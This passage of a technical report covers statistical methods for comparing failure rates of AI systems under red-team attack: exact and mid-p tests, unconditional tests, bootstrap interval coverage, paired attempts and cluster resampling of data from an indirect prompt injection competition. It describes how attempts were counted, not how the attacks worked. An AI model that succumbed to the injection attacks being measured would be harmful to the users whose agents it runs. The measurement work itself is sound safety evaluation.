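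Unequal numbers of attempts change the minimum number of failures needed for significance, in opposite directions for the two systems. If system A has 500 attempts and system B has 2,000, each failure belongs to system B with a probability of about 0.8 when the systems are equally robust. If system A has no failures, system B needs 17 for the doubled p-value to fall below 0.05, because 0.8¹⁷ is about 2.3%. If system B has no failures, system A needs only three. Giving the new, supposedly safer system fewer attempts than the old one therefore makes an improvement much harder to demonstrate.

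### What discreteness costs

With eleven failures, the test is significant at the 0.05 level only when they split 1 and 10 or more unevenly between the two systems. Equally robust systems produce such splits 1.1% of the time, so the test's size is 1.1% instead of 5%. Counting the next split, 2 and 9, as significant would raise the size to 6.4%.

Sondhi and Rice prove in an appendix that averaging over the possible totals cannot remove this loss. For each total number of failures, the false-alarm rate is at or below the cut-off. The overall rate averages these rates, weighted by how often each total occurs, so it is also below the cut-off, and often far below when failures are rare. With three expected failures per system, the permutation test's overall false-alarm rate is about 1.2%, whereas the percentile bootstrap interval excludes zero in about 4.7% of such evaluations. With 5.5 expected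 failures per system, the permutation test's rate is a little over 2%.

Discreteness also raises p-values in general. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) takes two groups of 100 and calculates Fisher's p-value for all 10,201 possible pairs of counts. When the two groups have the same true rate, the average p-value in the paper's example is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a continuous p-value. This report's example with eleven failures happens to have the same average. Evaluators who compare many pairs of systems should therefore expect many large p-values even if nothing is wrong with their data.

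This reduces the test's power. If the true failure rates equal those observed in the example (0.4% and 1.8%), a new evaluation with 500 attempts per system gives a significant result only 46% of the time.

In theory, a test can have a false positive rate of exactly 5% if it draws a random number whenever the result falls on the boundary. In the example, this test would always declare a difference at 1 and 10, and would do so 73% of the time at 2 and 9. Fay and Hunsberger note that a randomized version of the one-sided test has the best power among all unbiased tests, meaning those that are at least as likely to declare a difference when there is one as when there is none. But nobody uses it, because two evaluators with the same data could reach different conclusions, as they would 39% of the time at 2 and 9. Evaluators can also disagree in this way if they run a permutation test with too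 few shuffles.

### Why the bootstrap interval and the permutation test disagree

The percentile interval for the example, 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points, excludes zero, but the permutation p-value of 0.064 is not significant. Both are the values that infinitely many resamples would give, so using more resamples would not remove the disagreement.

The bootstrap and the permutation test disagree even though their distributions have almost the same spread. The difference between the two failure counts has a standard deviation of 3.29 failures among bootstrap resamples and 3.30 among shuffles. Each method compares the share of results in one tail with 2.5%. System B has at least seven more failures than system A in 3.20% of shuffles. It has no more failures than system A in 1.86% of bootstrap resamples, and those results are also at least seven failures from the centre of their distribution.

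The pooled bootstrap lies between the two methods, so it can be used to separate the two causes. Like the permutation test, it assumes a common failure rate (1.1% here), but it lets the total number of failures vary. 2.43% of its distribution lies in the tail.

The gap between 3.20% and 2.43% comes from fixing the total number of failures. With exactly eleven failures, the difference between the two counts must be odd. The observed difference of seven has a probability of 2.63%, all of which is included in the p-value. When the total varies, even differences are also possible, so the probability is spread over more values and less of it falls exactly on the observed difference.

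The figure drops from 2.43% to 1.86% because the ordinary bootstrap resamples each system at its own observed rate instead of a common one. System B's count then varies much more than system A's. A count with a mean of nine has a longer tail above the mean than below it, and the difference is therefore skewed too. Zero lies on the side with the shorter tail, so fewer resamples reach it. If the systems were equally robust, their counts would vary equally and the skew would cancel out, so the common rate is the better assumption for a p-value.

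With 500 attempts per system and at most eleven failures in total, the bootstrap interval excludes zero while the permutation p-value is above 0.05 for exactly four splits of the failures between the two systems: 0 and 4, 0 and 5, 1 and 7, and 2 and 9. The opposite conflict does not occur.

### The mid-p value

The simplest correction for the probability concentrated on the observed split is to count only half of it. Fay and Hunsberger define the mid-p value as the probability of more extreme results plus half the probability of the observed one. In the example, the one-sided value is 0.56% plus half of 2.63%, or 1.88%. Doubling it gives a two-sided value of 0.038, so the result is now significant at the 0.05 level. Of the four splits on which the bootstrap interval and the permutation test disagree, only the split of 0 and 4 stays above 0.05, with a mid-p value of 0.062.

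When the systems are equally robust, a one-sided mid-p value averages exactly one half, as a continuous p-value would. However, a mid-p test does not guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%. Among evaluations with eleven failures in total, the rate is 6.4%, because the test now counts a split of 2 and 9 as significant. Lower rates at other totals offset this, so the overall rate is about 4% with 5.5 expected failures per system and about 3% with three. Fay and Hunsberger report a more extensive calculation by Hirji, Tan and Elashoff, in which the mid-p test kept its false alarm rate at or below 5% in roughly 90 to 95% of 3,125 combinations of sample sizes and true rates.

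In the example's setting, with true rates of 0.4% and 1.8%, the mid-p test raises the power from 46% to 56% without extra attempts, because it also treats splits that are one failure less lopsided as significant.

A 1969 proof by Altham, cited by Bowyer and colleagues, shows how cautious Fisher's test is. The test's one-sided p-value equals a Bayesian probability under a very pessimistic starting assumption. In the example, this assumption amounts to adding one invented failure to system A, which looks more robust, and one invented resisted attempt to system B. With these additions, the probability that system A is actually less robust is 3.2%. Under the neutral starting assumption that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, it is about 1.9%, almost the same as the one-sided mid-p value.

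### Tests that let the total vary

Another remedy is to use an unconditional test, which does not fix the total number of failures. Two systems with 500 attempts each can produce 501 × 501, or 251,001, pairs of failure counts. If both systems have the same failure rate, a formula gives the probability of each pair, and the p-value is the total probability of all pairs at least as extreme as the observed one. Unconditional tests require two decisions that Fisher's test avoids.

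The calculation requires the common failure rate, which is unknown. In the 1940s, Barnard proposed calculating the p-value for every possible common rate and reporting the largest, which keeps the false-alarm rate from exceeding the chosen level. In 1990, Storer and Kim proposed using only the pooled observed rate, here 11 in 1,000, which Sondhi and Rice describe as the approximate unconditional test. It is a parametric bootstrap test with unlimited resamples, and if the evaluator measures the gap by the plain difference in rates, it is identical to the ideal pooled bootstrap test. Its false-alarm rate can exceed the chosen level, though the excess was mild in Sondhi and Rice's calculations. Those calculations used a cut-off of 0.00000005, so they provide little evidence about the false-alarm rate at a cut-off of 0.05. In *Exact Tests and Exact Confidence Intervals*, a dissertation on vaccine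 studies, Mukhopadhyay found that a test based on Storer and Kim's idea combined a low false-alarm rate with high power.

The other is the meaning of "at least as extreme". When the total is fixed, every sensible measure ranks the splits in the same order. When it varies, someone has to decide whether 0 and 6 is more extreme than 2 and 9, and different measures give different answers. Boschloo's test ranks the pairs by their Fisher p-value. A score test ranks them by the difference divided by its standard error under a common rate. The choice has a large effect on the example:

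| Test | Common rates considered | Two-sided p-value for 2 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | none needed | 0.064 |
| Boschloo's test | all | about 0.057 |
| Pooled bootstrap, plain difference | 1.1% only | 0.049 |
| Storer and Kim's test, score statistic | 1.1% only | 0.039 |
| Unconditional score test | all | about 0.039 |
| Mid-p version of Fisher's test | none needed | 0.038 |
| Unconditional test, plain difference | all | about 0.68 |

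The p-value in the last row is large because the maximum includes a failure rate of 50%, even though the data rule that rate out. If both systems failed half the time, each would have about 250 failures, and a gap of seven or more between the counts would be common. Fay and Hunsberger recommend ranking by the plain difference, with a rule for breaking ties, when the quantity of interest is the difference in rates. They base this on power comparisons that include cases such as 20 observations per group with success rates of 40% and 80%. The recommendation does not hold when failures are rare, and here the p-value stays above 0.6 even with the tie-breaking rule.

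A correction by Berger and Boos limits how much implausible common rates can raise the p-value. The evaluator calculates a confidence interval for the common rate with a small error probability, searches for the maximum p-value only within that interval, and adds the error probability to the result. With an error probability of 0.001, the interval in the example runs from about 0.3% to 2.7%. Boschloo's p-value falls from about 0.057 to about 0.044, because the original maximum occurs at a common rate near 40%, outside the interval. The test based on the plain difference still gives about 0.20, so the correction does not compensate for a poor ranking of outcomes.

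Lloyd's method combines the two ways of handling the common rate. It calculates Storer and Kim's p-value for every pair of counts, ranks the pairs by that p-value, and then uses the new ranking to calculate the maximum p-value over all common rates. This last step restores the guarantee. Fay and Hunsberger report that the result is generally smaller than the maximum based on the original ranking. Repeating the procedure barely reduces it further.

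Computing time is no longer an obstacle. Sondhi and Rice reduced one calculation for two groups of 500 from 15.3 seconds to 0.05 seconds by skipping pairs of counts with negligible probability. *Unconditional Exact Tests in the exact2x2 R package* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2026) describes free software that offers several rankings and the mid-p and Berger-Boos adjustments.

### The dispute over fixing the total

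Statisticians have disagreed since the 1940s about whether a test should fix the total. Barnard was the first to propose letting it vary, but he later abandoned his test. When Frank Yates defended fixing the total in a 1984 paper, Barnard and most of the other discussants agreed with him.

Yates's main argument is that the total number of failures carries almost no information about which system is more robust. Eleven failures in 1,000 attempts reflect how strong the attacks were in general, and only the split between the systems bears on the comparison, so it is reasonable to judge that split against other splits of the same eleven failures. Ding and Dasgupta object that the total does carry some information about the difference. Chernoff showed that it does, but also that the amount is small unless the two rates are very far apart.

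*What is a randomization test?* (2022) bases a stronger argument on how the data arise. Suppose that an evaluator has 1,000 attack prompts and randomly assigns 500 to each system. The null hypothesis is that every prompt would have had the same outcome on either system. The eleven prompts that succeeded would then have succeeded under any assignment, so the hypothesis itself fixes the total, and a test that lets the total vary does not test this hypothesis. If evaluators instead run separate attempts on each system without random assignment, fixing the total is merely a convenient way to remove the unknown common rate from the calculation. The paper argues that much of the controversy comes from confusing these two situations.

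Most red-team evaluations are of the second kind, which strengthens the case for letting the total vary. Repeating the evaluation would not produce exactly eleven failures again, so the false-alarm rate over real repetitions is an average over many totals. For Fisher's test, that average is far below 5%, and the test misses real differences as a result. Boschloo proved that his test is uniformly more powerful than Fisher's while keeping the same guarantee.

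Yates also replied to the argument from power, saying that the loss of power matters only to someone who judges every p-value against a fixed cut-off. He thought that researchers should report the p-value instead. This advice removes most of the disagreement in the example. Apart from the misguided last row, the p-values in the table run from 0.038 to 0.064. They are all moderate evidence that system B is less robust, and they look contradictory only because some fall below the 0.05 cut-off and others above it.

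An evaluator who needs a yes-or-no result has to choose a test before seeing the counts, because the choice of test alone determines the result here. Fisher's test is safest for a claim that others will rely on, and any reader can check it from the four counts. If missing a real weakness would be worse than a false alarm, the mid-p version is easier to justify, and its false-alarm rate is usually still below 5%.

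### Two-sided p-values and matching intervals

When the two systems have equal numbers of attempts, the distribution of splits is symmetric and doubling the one-sided p-value is uncontroversial. With unequal numbers, the distribution is lopsided, and *On two-sided p-values for non-symmetric distributions* (2008) describes a continuing controversy about which outcomes in the opposite direction to count.

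Fay and Hunsberger compare three rules for two-sided p-values on an example with 8 events among 14 observations in one group and 1 among 7 in the other. Doubling the one-sided p-value gives 0.157. The Fisher-Irwin rule adds up the probabilities of all splits that are no more probable than the observed one, and gives 0.159. Blaker's rule adds to the observed tail the largest opposite tail that is no more probable, and gives 0.087. The last two rules often agree, but here Blaker's rule excludes a split that Fisher-Irwin counts, because the opposite tail that includes it is slightly more probable than the observed tail.

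The Fisher-Irwin rule, the default in the statistics programs R and SAS, can give a significant p-value together with a 95% interval that includes the null value. Fay and Hunsberger show this with 7 events in 262 observations and 30 in 494. The null hypothesis is an odds ratio of 1, where the odds are the number of events divided by the number of non-events. Its p-value is 0.04996, so the difference is just significant at the 5% level. But the p-values for odds ratios of 0.99 and 1.01 are slightly above 0.05. A 95% interval that contains every odds ratio with a p-value above 0.05 must therefore include 1, and it runs from 0.177 to 1.014.

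Doubling avoids this problem and lets the evaluator state which system is less robust. Fay and Hunsberger recommend pairing it with a melded interval, which combines the Clopper-Pearson limits of the two rates and excludes zero exactly when the doubled Fisher p-value is significant at the corresponding level. In the example, the melded interval runs from about −0.1 to 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.2 to 2.8 for the percentile bootstrap. Extensive calculations support at least 95% coverage for the melded interval, although Fay and Hunsberger say a rigorous proof is still missing.

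### Paired attempts

When testers run the same 500 attacks against both systems, the sign-flip test depends only on the discordant pairs, the attacks on which exactly one system fails. If the systems are equally robust, each is equally likely to be the one that fails. With *n* discordant pairs, the number in which system B fails therefore follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and probability 1/2. The exact McNemar test computes its p-value from this distribution, so random sign flips are unnecessary, just as random shuffles are for independent attempts.

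The probability that all *n* pairs favor the same system, whichever system that is, is 2^(1−*n*). Five such pairs give a p-value of 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so a significant result at the 0.05 level needs at least six. This minimum is the same whether the testers ran 50 attacks or 50,000, because attacks that both systems resist don't show which one is more robust.

The two failure counts do not determine the p-value of a paired comparison. If system A fails on 2 of the 500 attacks and system B on 9, the result depends on how many attacks defeat both:

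| Attacks that defeat both systems | Discordant pairs (only A fails, only B fails) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 9 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 1 and 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0 and 7 | 0.016 |

In the last row, every attack that defeats system A also defeats system B, and seven more defeat only system B. The same counts from two separate sets of attacks would be much weaker evidence. A reader cannot tell from the two attack success rates alone which of the three rows applies, so an evaluation that used the same attacks on both systems should publish the number of discordant pairs in each direction.

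Discreteness makes the test as conservative as it is for independent attempts. With eleven discordant pairs, the test is significant only when they split 1 to 10 or more unevenly, and its size is 1.2%. The mid-p value is again a possible remedy, and is 0.039 for a split of 2 to 9.

The bootstrap and the sign-flip test can also disagree on paired data. Suppose system B alone fails in four pairs and the two systems have the same outcome in every other pair. A bootstrap that resamples whole pairs omits all four in only 1.8% of resamples, so its interval excludes zero. The sign-flip p-value is 0.125, because the four differences all have the same sign in one-eighth of the possible sign assignments.

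The coin-toss argument also requires that the attacks favour neither system. If attackers developed their prompts against system B and then reused them on system A, system B would fail more often in discordant pairs even if the two systems were equally robust against attacks designed specifically for each. A small p-value from reused prompts may therefore reflect which system the prompts were developed against.

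## Simulation studies of intervals and tests at small counts

Simulation can handle paired and clustered results, for which exact calculation becomes laborious. The studies below come from language-model evaluation, rare-event statistics and medicine. They need careful reading because most average over event rates far above the failure rate of a robust system.

### Four designs for language-model evaluations

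For each experiment, Bowyer and colleagues draw 100 true success rates at random. For each rate, they generate 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), so they estimate coverage at each size from 20,000 data sets. They compute every interval at 100 nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%. The bootstrap uses *B* = 10,000 resamples, which leaves little Monte Carlo error. Over five repetitions with different seeds, the standard error of the coverage was about 0.1 percentage points or less.

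The first experiment draws a single system's true rate uniformly between 0 and 1. In small samples, the normal approximation and the percentile bootstrap both fell well short of their nominal coverage. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval from the normal approximation covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the nominal level at every sample size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals exceeded it. The normal and bootstrap intervals were also wider than the Wilson and Bayesian intervals at the same actual coverage.

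The second experiment compares two independent systems, each with its own uniformly drawn rate. Normal-approximation intervals for the difference in rates again had coverage far below target when there were few questions. Using the t distribution instead improved coverage, but the intervals became more than 100 percentage points wide in the smallest samples. The Bayesian interval for the difference uses quantiles of the differences between pairs of rates drawn from the two updated beta distributions. Bayesian intervals had close to nominal coverage at all sample sizes for both the difference and the odds ratio. Intervals for the odds ratio based on Fisher's test covered the true value too often, and bootstrap intervals for it reached widths of around 10¹⁴.

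For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues simulate two systems whose results on the same question tend to agree. For each question, they draw two correlated, normally distributed numbers, one per system, and count an answer as correct if its number is above zero. They set the means to give each system the intended success rate. The correlation varies between data sets and averages one third. In small samples, the intervals from every non-Bayesian method they tried covered the true difference much too rarely.

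The fourth experiment groups questions into tasks, each with its own success rate that varies around the system's overall rate. The strength of the clustering is random and often considerable. In a typical data set, results on two questions from the same task have a correlation of about 0.6. Intervals that ignored the tasks failed, and so did the normal approximation with clustered standard errors, a common correction for correlated results. Only a Bayesian model that included the task-level variation had the right coverage at all sizes.

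### What averaging over true rates conceals

The Bayesian 95% intervals must have 95% average coverage in these experiments if they are computed correctly, because each experiment draws the true rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian analysis uses as its prior. Given any data set, the true rate then has a 95% probability of lying in the interval, so the average coverage over many data sets is also 95%. The simulation therefore checks the computation but cannot show how well the method works when the prior is wrong. Wilson's interval does not use a prior, so its good average coverage is more informative.

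The uniform distribution of true rates also explains most of the normal approximation's shortfall in coverage. If every true rate is equally likely, so is every number of correct answers from 0 to N. With 100 questions, the answers are therefore all right or all wrong in 2/101 of data sets, or about 2%. The interval then shrinks to a single point and misses the true rate, which accounts for about 1.9 of the 2.5 percentage points between 95% and 92.5%. With three questions, the answers are all right or all wrong in half of data sets, so neither the normal approximation nor the bootstrap can have an average coverage above 50%.

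The frequency of infinite intervals in the simulation also confirms this reasoning. The upper limit of Fisher's interval for the odds ratio is infinite if the first system gets everything right or the second gets everything wrong. With uniform rates, the probability of this is 1 − (N/(N + 1))², which gives 43.8%, 17.4%, 6.3% and 2.0% for the four sizes. Bowyer and colleagues found infinite widths in 43.5%, 17%, 6.5% and 1.9% of cases.

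The average coverage of 92.5% combines many failure rates at which the method works well with a few at which it has very low coverage. For a system that fails 0.5% of the time, tested 100 times, the percentile bootstrap interval has a coverage of only 39%. Such low rates rarely appear in the simulation. Among 100 uniformly drawn rates, there is a 67% chance that none is as low as system A's 0.4%.

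*New Intervals for the Difference Between Two Independent Binomial Proportions*, a medical statistics paper, proposes an interval that had the best average coverage of those it compared but could have poor coverage when both true rates were close to 0 or 1. Choosing an interval by average coverage could therefore lead to poor coverage when comparing two AI systems that almost never fail.

### The runs closest to zero

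In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues change the distribution of the true rates without changing the Bayesian analysis. One version concentrates the rates around 1/6, with practically none below 5%. They report that the mismatch can make Bayesian intervals too wide in small samples, but that this problem fades fairly quickly as the sample grows. The Bayesian method's coverage was generally no lower than that of the normal approximation. This is evidence in its favour, but at rates ten or more times higher than those of the most robust AI systems.

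Other runs keep the true success rate fixed, at 50%, 80% or 95%, with 3,000 data sets for each. The last of these is the most useful for rare failures. A system that succeeds 95% of the time fails 5% of the time, so the four sample sizes correspond to 0.15, 0.5, 1.5 and 5 expected failures. Bowyer and colleagues describe the results as much the same as in their other runs. Exact calculation for this design gives the following coverage for 95% intervals:

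| Questions | Expected failures | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson and beta intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 14% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 91% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 78% | 94% |
| 100 | 5 | 85% or 96% | 97% |

The last bootstrap entry has two values because some intervals end at exactly 5%. Coverage is 96% if those intervals count as containing the true rate and 85% if they don't. At 0.5 and 1.5 expected failures, the figures are within a percentage point of those for 500 attempts, although the samples are much smaller.

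The table also shows that coverage of the Wilson and Bayesian intervals falls below its average at some failure rates near zero. Wilson coverage is lowest, at about 84%, just below 0.18 expected failures, because the interval for a single failure starts above the true rate. Coverage of the beta interval falls to about 78% just below 0.24 expected failures, and to zero below 0.025, where even the interval for no failures starts above the true rate. All these misses overstate the failure rate, so they are less harmful in a safety evaluation than the bootstrap's misses, which mostly understate it.

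### Millions of attempts and few failures

A simulation designed for rare events confirms that a large number of attempts is no protection. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, were interested in safety tests of autonomous vehicles and similar systems, where investigators may be able to run enormous numbers of trials. They set the true rate at one in a million and varied the number of trials from 5 million to 100 million. Over 100,000 repetitions of each setting, the 95% intervals had this coverage:

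| Expected failures | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

Exact calculation reproduces the first two rows to within about 0.1 percentage points. The paper's text gives 85.8% for the normal approximation at five expected failures, but exact calculation confirms the table's figure of 87.0%.

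Bai and Lam did not include the bootstrap, but its coverage is easy to calculate for the same design. The percentile interval covers the true rate 87.0% of the time just above 5 expected failures and 92.6% just above 10. The normal approximation has the same coverage at these two points because both intervals contain the true rate for exactly the same failure counts. By Mammen's theorem, the two methods work or fail together in large samples, and here they also agree with few failures.

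In these results, the normal approximation, and with it the bootstrap, needs roughly 30 to 50 expected failures before its coverage stays within about two percentage points of 95%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues that the margin of error should be judged relative to the rate itself, and considers true rates from one in a million to one in ten and relative margins from 5% to 75%. By the normal formula, a 75% margin takes about 7 expected failures, a 50% margin about 15 and a 20% margin about 96, so an evaluation with two failures has too few for even the 75% margin.

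### Attacking until a fixed number of failures

Evaluators who can generate attempts easily could keep attacking until they reach a fixed number of failures, such as five. The number of attempts is then random, and testing cannot end with no failures unless the evaluators give up. Bai and Lam simulated this design too. With five failures, coverage was 95.7% for the 95% normal interval, 92.5% for Wilson's, and 95.0% for an exact interval adapted to the design. The exact interval no longer has excess coverage because the number of attempts can take so many values that discreteness hardly matters.

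The normal and Wilson intervals usually miss the true rate in opposite directions, which total coverage does not show. For five failures, exact calculation shows that the normal interval lies entirely below the true rate in 4.3% of evaluations and entirely above it in less than 0.1%. Wilson's interval lies entirely below it in 0.9% and entirely above it in 6.6%. The normal interval has better total coverage, but nearly all its misses make the system look safer than it is.

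The number of attempts needed to observe five failures is unpredictable. It averages 1,250 if the true failure rate is 0.4%, and 50,000 if it is 0.01%. Testers therefore need to set a maximum number of attempts, and the interval has to allow for the possibility that they reach it before the fifth failure.

### Two-group comparisons in medical statistics

Clinical researchers have long had to compare rare outcomes, such as side effects, between two groups. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, warn that the available intervals can give markedly different results, and that the traditional normal approximation performs poorly unless the sample is large. Much of the work in this field computes coverage exactly for many pairs of true rates instead of simulating it.

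Krishnamoorthy and Zhang (2015), in *Approximate and Fiducial Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Two Binomial Proportions*, drew 10,000 pairs of rates at random and kept those with at least two expected events and two expected non-events in each group. With 30 people per group, the normal-approximation interval had a median coverage of 94.0% but a minimum of 85.5%. With groups of 50 and 100 people, the minimum was 86.7%. Adding half an event and half a non-event to each group, then applying nearly the same formula, raised these minimums to 92.6% and 93.6%.

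They also compared two better-known methods. Newcombe's interval takes the distance from each observed rate to its Wilson limit and combines the two distances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example with 2 and 9 failures, system B's rate of 1.8% is 0.85 points above its lower Wilson limit, and system A's rate of 0.4% is 1.05 points below its upper one. The lower limit for the difference is therefore 1.4 − √(0.85² + 1.05²), or 0.05 points. The Miettinen-Nurminen method tests every candidate difference. For each one, it finds the pair of rates that best fits the data while differing by that amount, and uses those rates to calculate the standard error. The interval contains the differences that the test does not reject.

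Krishnamoorthy and Zhang extended the comparison to rates anywhere between 0 and 1. These two intervals had similar coverage and width at all the sample sizes they tried, as did a third, which simulates differences between two beta distributions after adding half a pseudo-count each to the failures and successes. Another interval, based on a simpler estimate of the standard error, did well on most pairs of rates, but its coverage could fall far below nominal when the rates were extreme.

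*Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial intervals for the difference between two binomial proportions* (2021) calculates the coverage of several 95% intervals for two groups of 10 with true rates of 10%, which gives one expected event per group. The normal approximation's coverage appears perfect, at 95.0%. The Agresti-Caffo interval, which adds one event and one non-event to each group and then uses the normal formula, covers the true difference 99.1% of the time, and the beta method with half pseudo-counts covers it 96.7% of the time.

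The normal approximation gets a perfect score only because the two true rates are equal. With 10 people per group, neither group has an event in 12.2% of trials, and the method then returns an interval from 0 to 0, which contains the true difference of 0. If those trials were counted as misses, its coverage would be 82.8%. When the rates are 10% and 70%, the normal approximation covers the true difference 91.5% of the time, and Agresti-Caffo covers it 94.5% of the time.

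The same accident probably explains a finding of Bowyer and colleagues on paired data. When they set the two systems' success rates equal, the normal and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage, but the Bayesian interval did better as the difference between the rates grew. An interval that collapses to the single point zero contains the true difference only if that difference is zero. Simulations with equal rates can therefore be used to measure false alarms, but they can greatly overstate how well an interval estimates a difference.

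### Bootstraps built on a different estimate

*Fully specified bootstrap confidence intervals for the difference* (2009) resamples each group using a median-unbiased estimate of its event rate instead of the observed rate. This estimate is about equally likely to be too high or too low, and it is above zero even when no events were observed. "Fully specified" means that the method lists every possible pair of resampled counts with its probability, so it has no Monte Carlo error.

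The paper reports better coverage in the tails than the normal approximation, Agresti-Caffo and a "quasi-exact" method by Chen. The new estimate of the difference also had a smaller mean squared error than the ordinary estimate over a certain range of true differences.

The repair helps only modestly when failures are rare. After zero failures, the median-unbiased estimate is usually defined as half the rate at which zero failures would have a probability of 50%. For 500 attempts this is 0.07%, or about a third of a failure. The 97.5th percentile of resamples drawn at that rate is two failures, so the upper end of the interval is about 0.4%. This improves on an interval from 0 to 0 but is still well below the Clopper-Pearson limit of 0.74%.

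*A smooth bootstrap procedure towards deriving confidence intervals for the relative risk* (2014) proposes a bootstrap for ratios that draws samples from a continuous curve instead of the observed outcomes. In simulations, the method's coverage and power matched or exceeded those of existing bootstrap and large-sample methods, particularly when the data were heavily unbalanced.

### The methods side by side

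Published comparisons use different group sizes and true rates, so their figures cannot be compared directly. The table below uses exact calculation to compare the main methods under the same conditions. It assumes equal and large numbers of attempts on both systems, so the failure counts follow Poisson distributions and the results depend only on the expected numbers of failures. With 500 attempts per system, the figures differ slightly from those in the table.

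A false alarm is an interval that excludes zero, or a p-value of 0.05 or less, when the systems are equally robust. The power column uses the example's observed counts as the expected counts. The last column gives the coverage of the interval for the difference when one system almost never fails and the other has 3.5 expected failures.

| Method | False alarms, 1 expected failure per system | 3 per system | 5 per system | Power, 2 and 9 expected | Coverage, nearly 0 and 3.5 expected |
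|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.4% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 57% | 86% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 1.4% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 56% | 85% |
| Percentile bootstrap with one failure and one resisted attempt added to each system | under 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 46% | 97% |
| Agresti-Caffo | under 0.1% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 48% | 97% |
| Newcombe | 0.3% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 56% | over 99% |
| Miettinen-Nurminen | 1.4% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 57% | 97% |
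| Bayesian difference with uniform starting assumption | 0.3% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 56% | 97% |
| Fisher's exact test | under 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 46% | – |
| Mid-p version of Fisher's test | 0.3% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 56% | – |
| Pooled bootstrap test, plain difference | 0.3% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 53% | – |

All ten methods keep false alarms below 5% at these rates, so a study that measured only false alarms would find nothing wrong with the percentile bootstrap. The methods differ in coverage, shown in the last column. With the normal approximation and the percentile bootstrap, about one interval in seven misses the true difference. Replacing the normal approximation with the Miettinen-Nurminen interval raises coverage to 97% here without changing the false-alarm rate or the power.

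Adding pseudo-counts before the bootstrap corrects the coverage but reduces the power from 56% to 46%. With up to 13 failures in total, the corrected bootstrap interval excludes zero for exactly the splits that are significant under Fisher's test. Someone who wants a cautious comparison could therefore use Fisher's test and get the same result without resampling.

The Bayesian difference and the mid-p test have identical figures because, for rare failures and equal numbers of attempts, the Bayesian probability that the apparently more robust system is actually the less robust one equals the one-sided mid-p value. An evaluator who reports the Bayesian interval therefore makes the same decisions as one who uses the mid-p test.

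The table omits Boschloo's test because its behaviour at higher shared failure rates limits which results it can declare significant at lower ones, and this limit depends on the number of attempts. With 500 attempts per system and at most 13 failures in total, it agrees with Fisher's test at the 0.05 level, so its false-alarm rate at three expected failures per system is also about 1.2%. It has little of the extra power here that makes it attractive in medical trials with common outcomes.

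The table also applies to paired attempts, where the same attacks run against both systems, if discordant pairs are rare. The numbers of discordant pairs in the two directions then behave like independent Poisson counts. The false-alarm rates and power for Fisher's test apply to the sign-flip test, and those for the mid-p version of Fisher's test apply to the mid-p sign-flip test. "Expected failures per system" becomes the expected number of discordant pairs in each direction. If most successful attacks defeat both systems, five expected failures per system may mean only one or two such pairs in each direction, which lowers the false-alarm rate.

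Software is a small obstacle to using the better intervals. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals for comparisons partly because Newcombe's interval is harder to implement and absent from standard libraries. However, it takes only a few lines of code once the Wilson limits are available. PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* describes several R packages for two-group comparisons. The gsDesign package computes score intervals such as Miettinen-Nurminen for differences and ratios. For the difference, cardx offers only the normal approximation, a method PSI AIMS advises against.

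## Competition data and the choice of what to resample

Most of the calculations so far assume that attempts are independent. But real attempts share scenarios, attackers and wording, so an evaluator has to decide which of these to resample. That decision can affect the width of an interval more than the choice of formula does. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, produced enough data to show how large the effect is.

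### What the competition counted

Participants chose a model and a scenario, wrote an attack in a web interface and saw how the agent responded. They could then submit the attack for judging, or revise it and try again. Every exchange counts as an attempt, submitted or not. After the organisers removed exact duplicates for the same model and scenario, 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 failures remained. Failures make up 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The published rates use attempts as the denominator, so a successful attack that its author never submitted counts as resisted.

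The 50 most active of the 464 participants account for about 88% of the activity. Even if activity were spread equally within that group and within the other 414, an average over the crowd would be only as precise as one over about 64 equally active people. This number is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of activity, and unevenness within either group lowers it.

Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly 60 failures in 12,000 attempts. The failures were bunched in 13 of the 37 scenarios, whereas 60 failures would have reached about 30 scenarios if all had been equally hard and had received equal numbers of attempts.

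### Sixty failures or twenty

An evaluator who resamples Opus 4.5's attempts one by one treats the 60 failures as independent. The relative standard error is then 1/√60, or 13%, and the interval runs from about 0.37% to 0.63%.

In a cluster bootstrap, the computer draws 37 scenarios with replacement instead and takes all the attempts that belong to each. Suppose that all C scenarios have the same number of attempts, that scenario *i* has *x*ᵢ failures, and that the total is *K*. One draw contributes *x*ᵢ failures with probability 1/C, so its variance is Σ*x*ᵢ²/C − (*K*/C)². The total over C draws has C times that variance. Dividing by *K*² gives

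(relative standard error)² = Σ(*x*ᵢ/*K*)² − 1/C.

The sum is smallest, at 1/*c*, when the failures are spread evenly over the *c* scenarios that have any. The relative standard error is therefore at least √(1/*c* − 1/C), which is 22% for 13 failing scenarios among 37. The effective number of failures is the number of independent failures that would give the same precision, and it equals one divided by the squared relative standard error. For Opus 4.5's 60 failures, it is at most 20.

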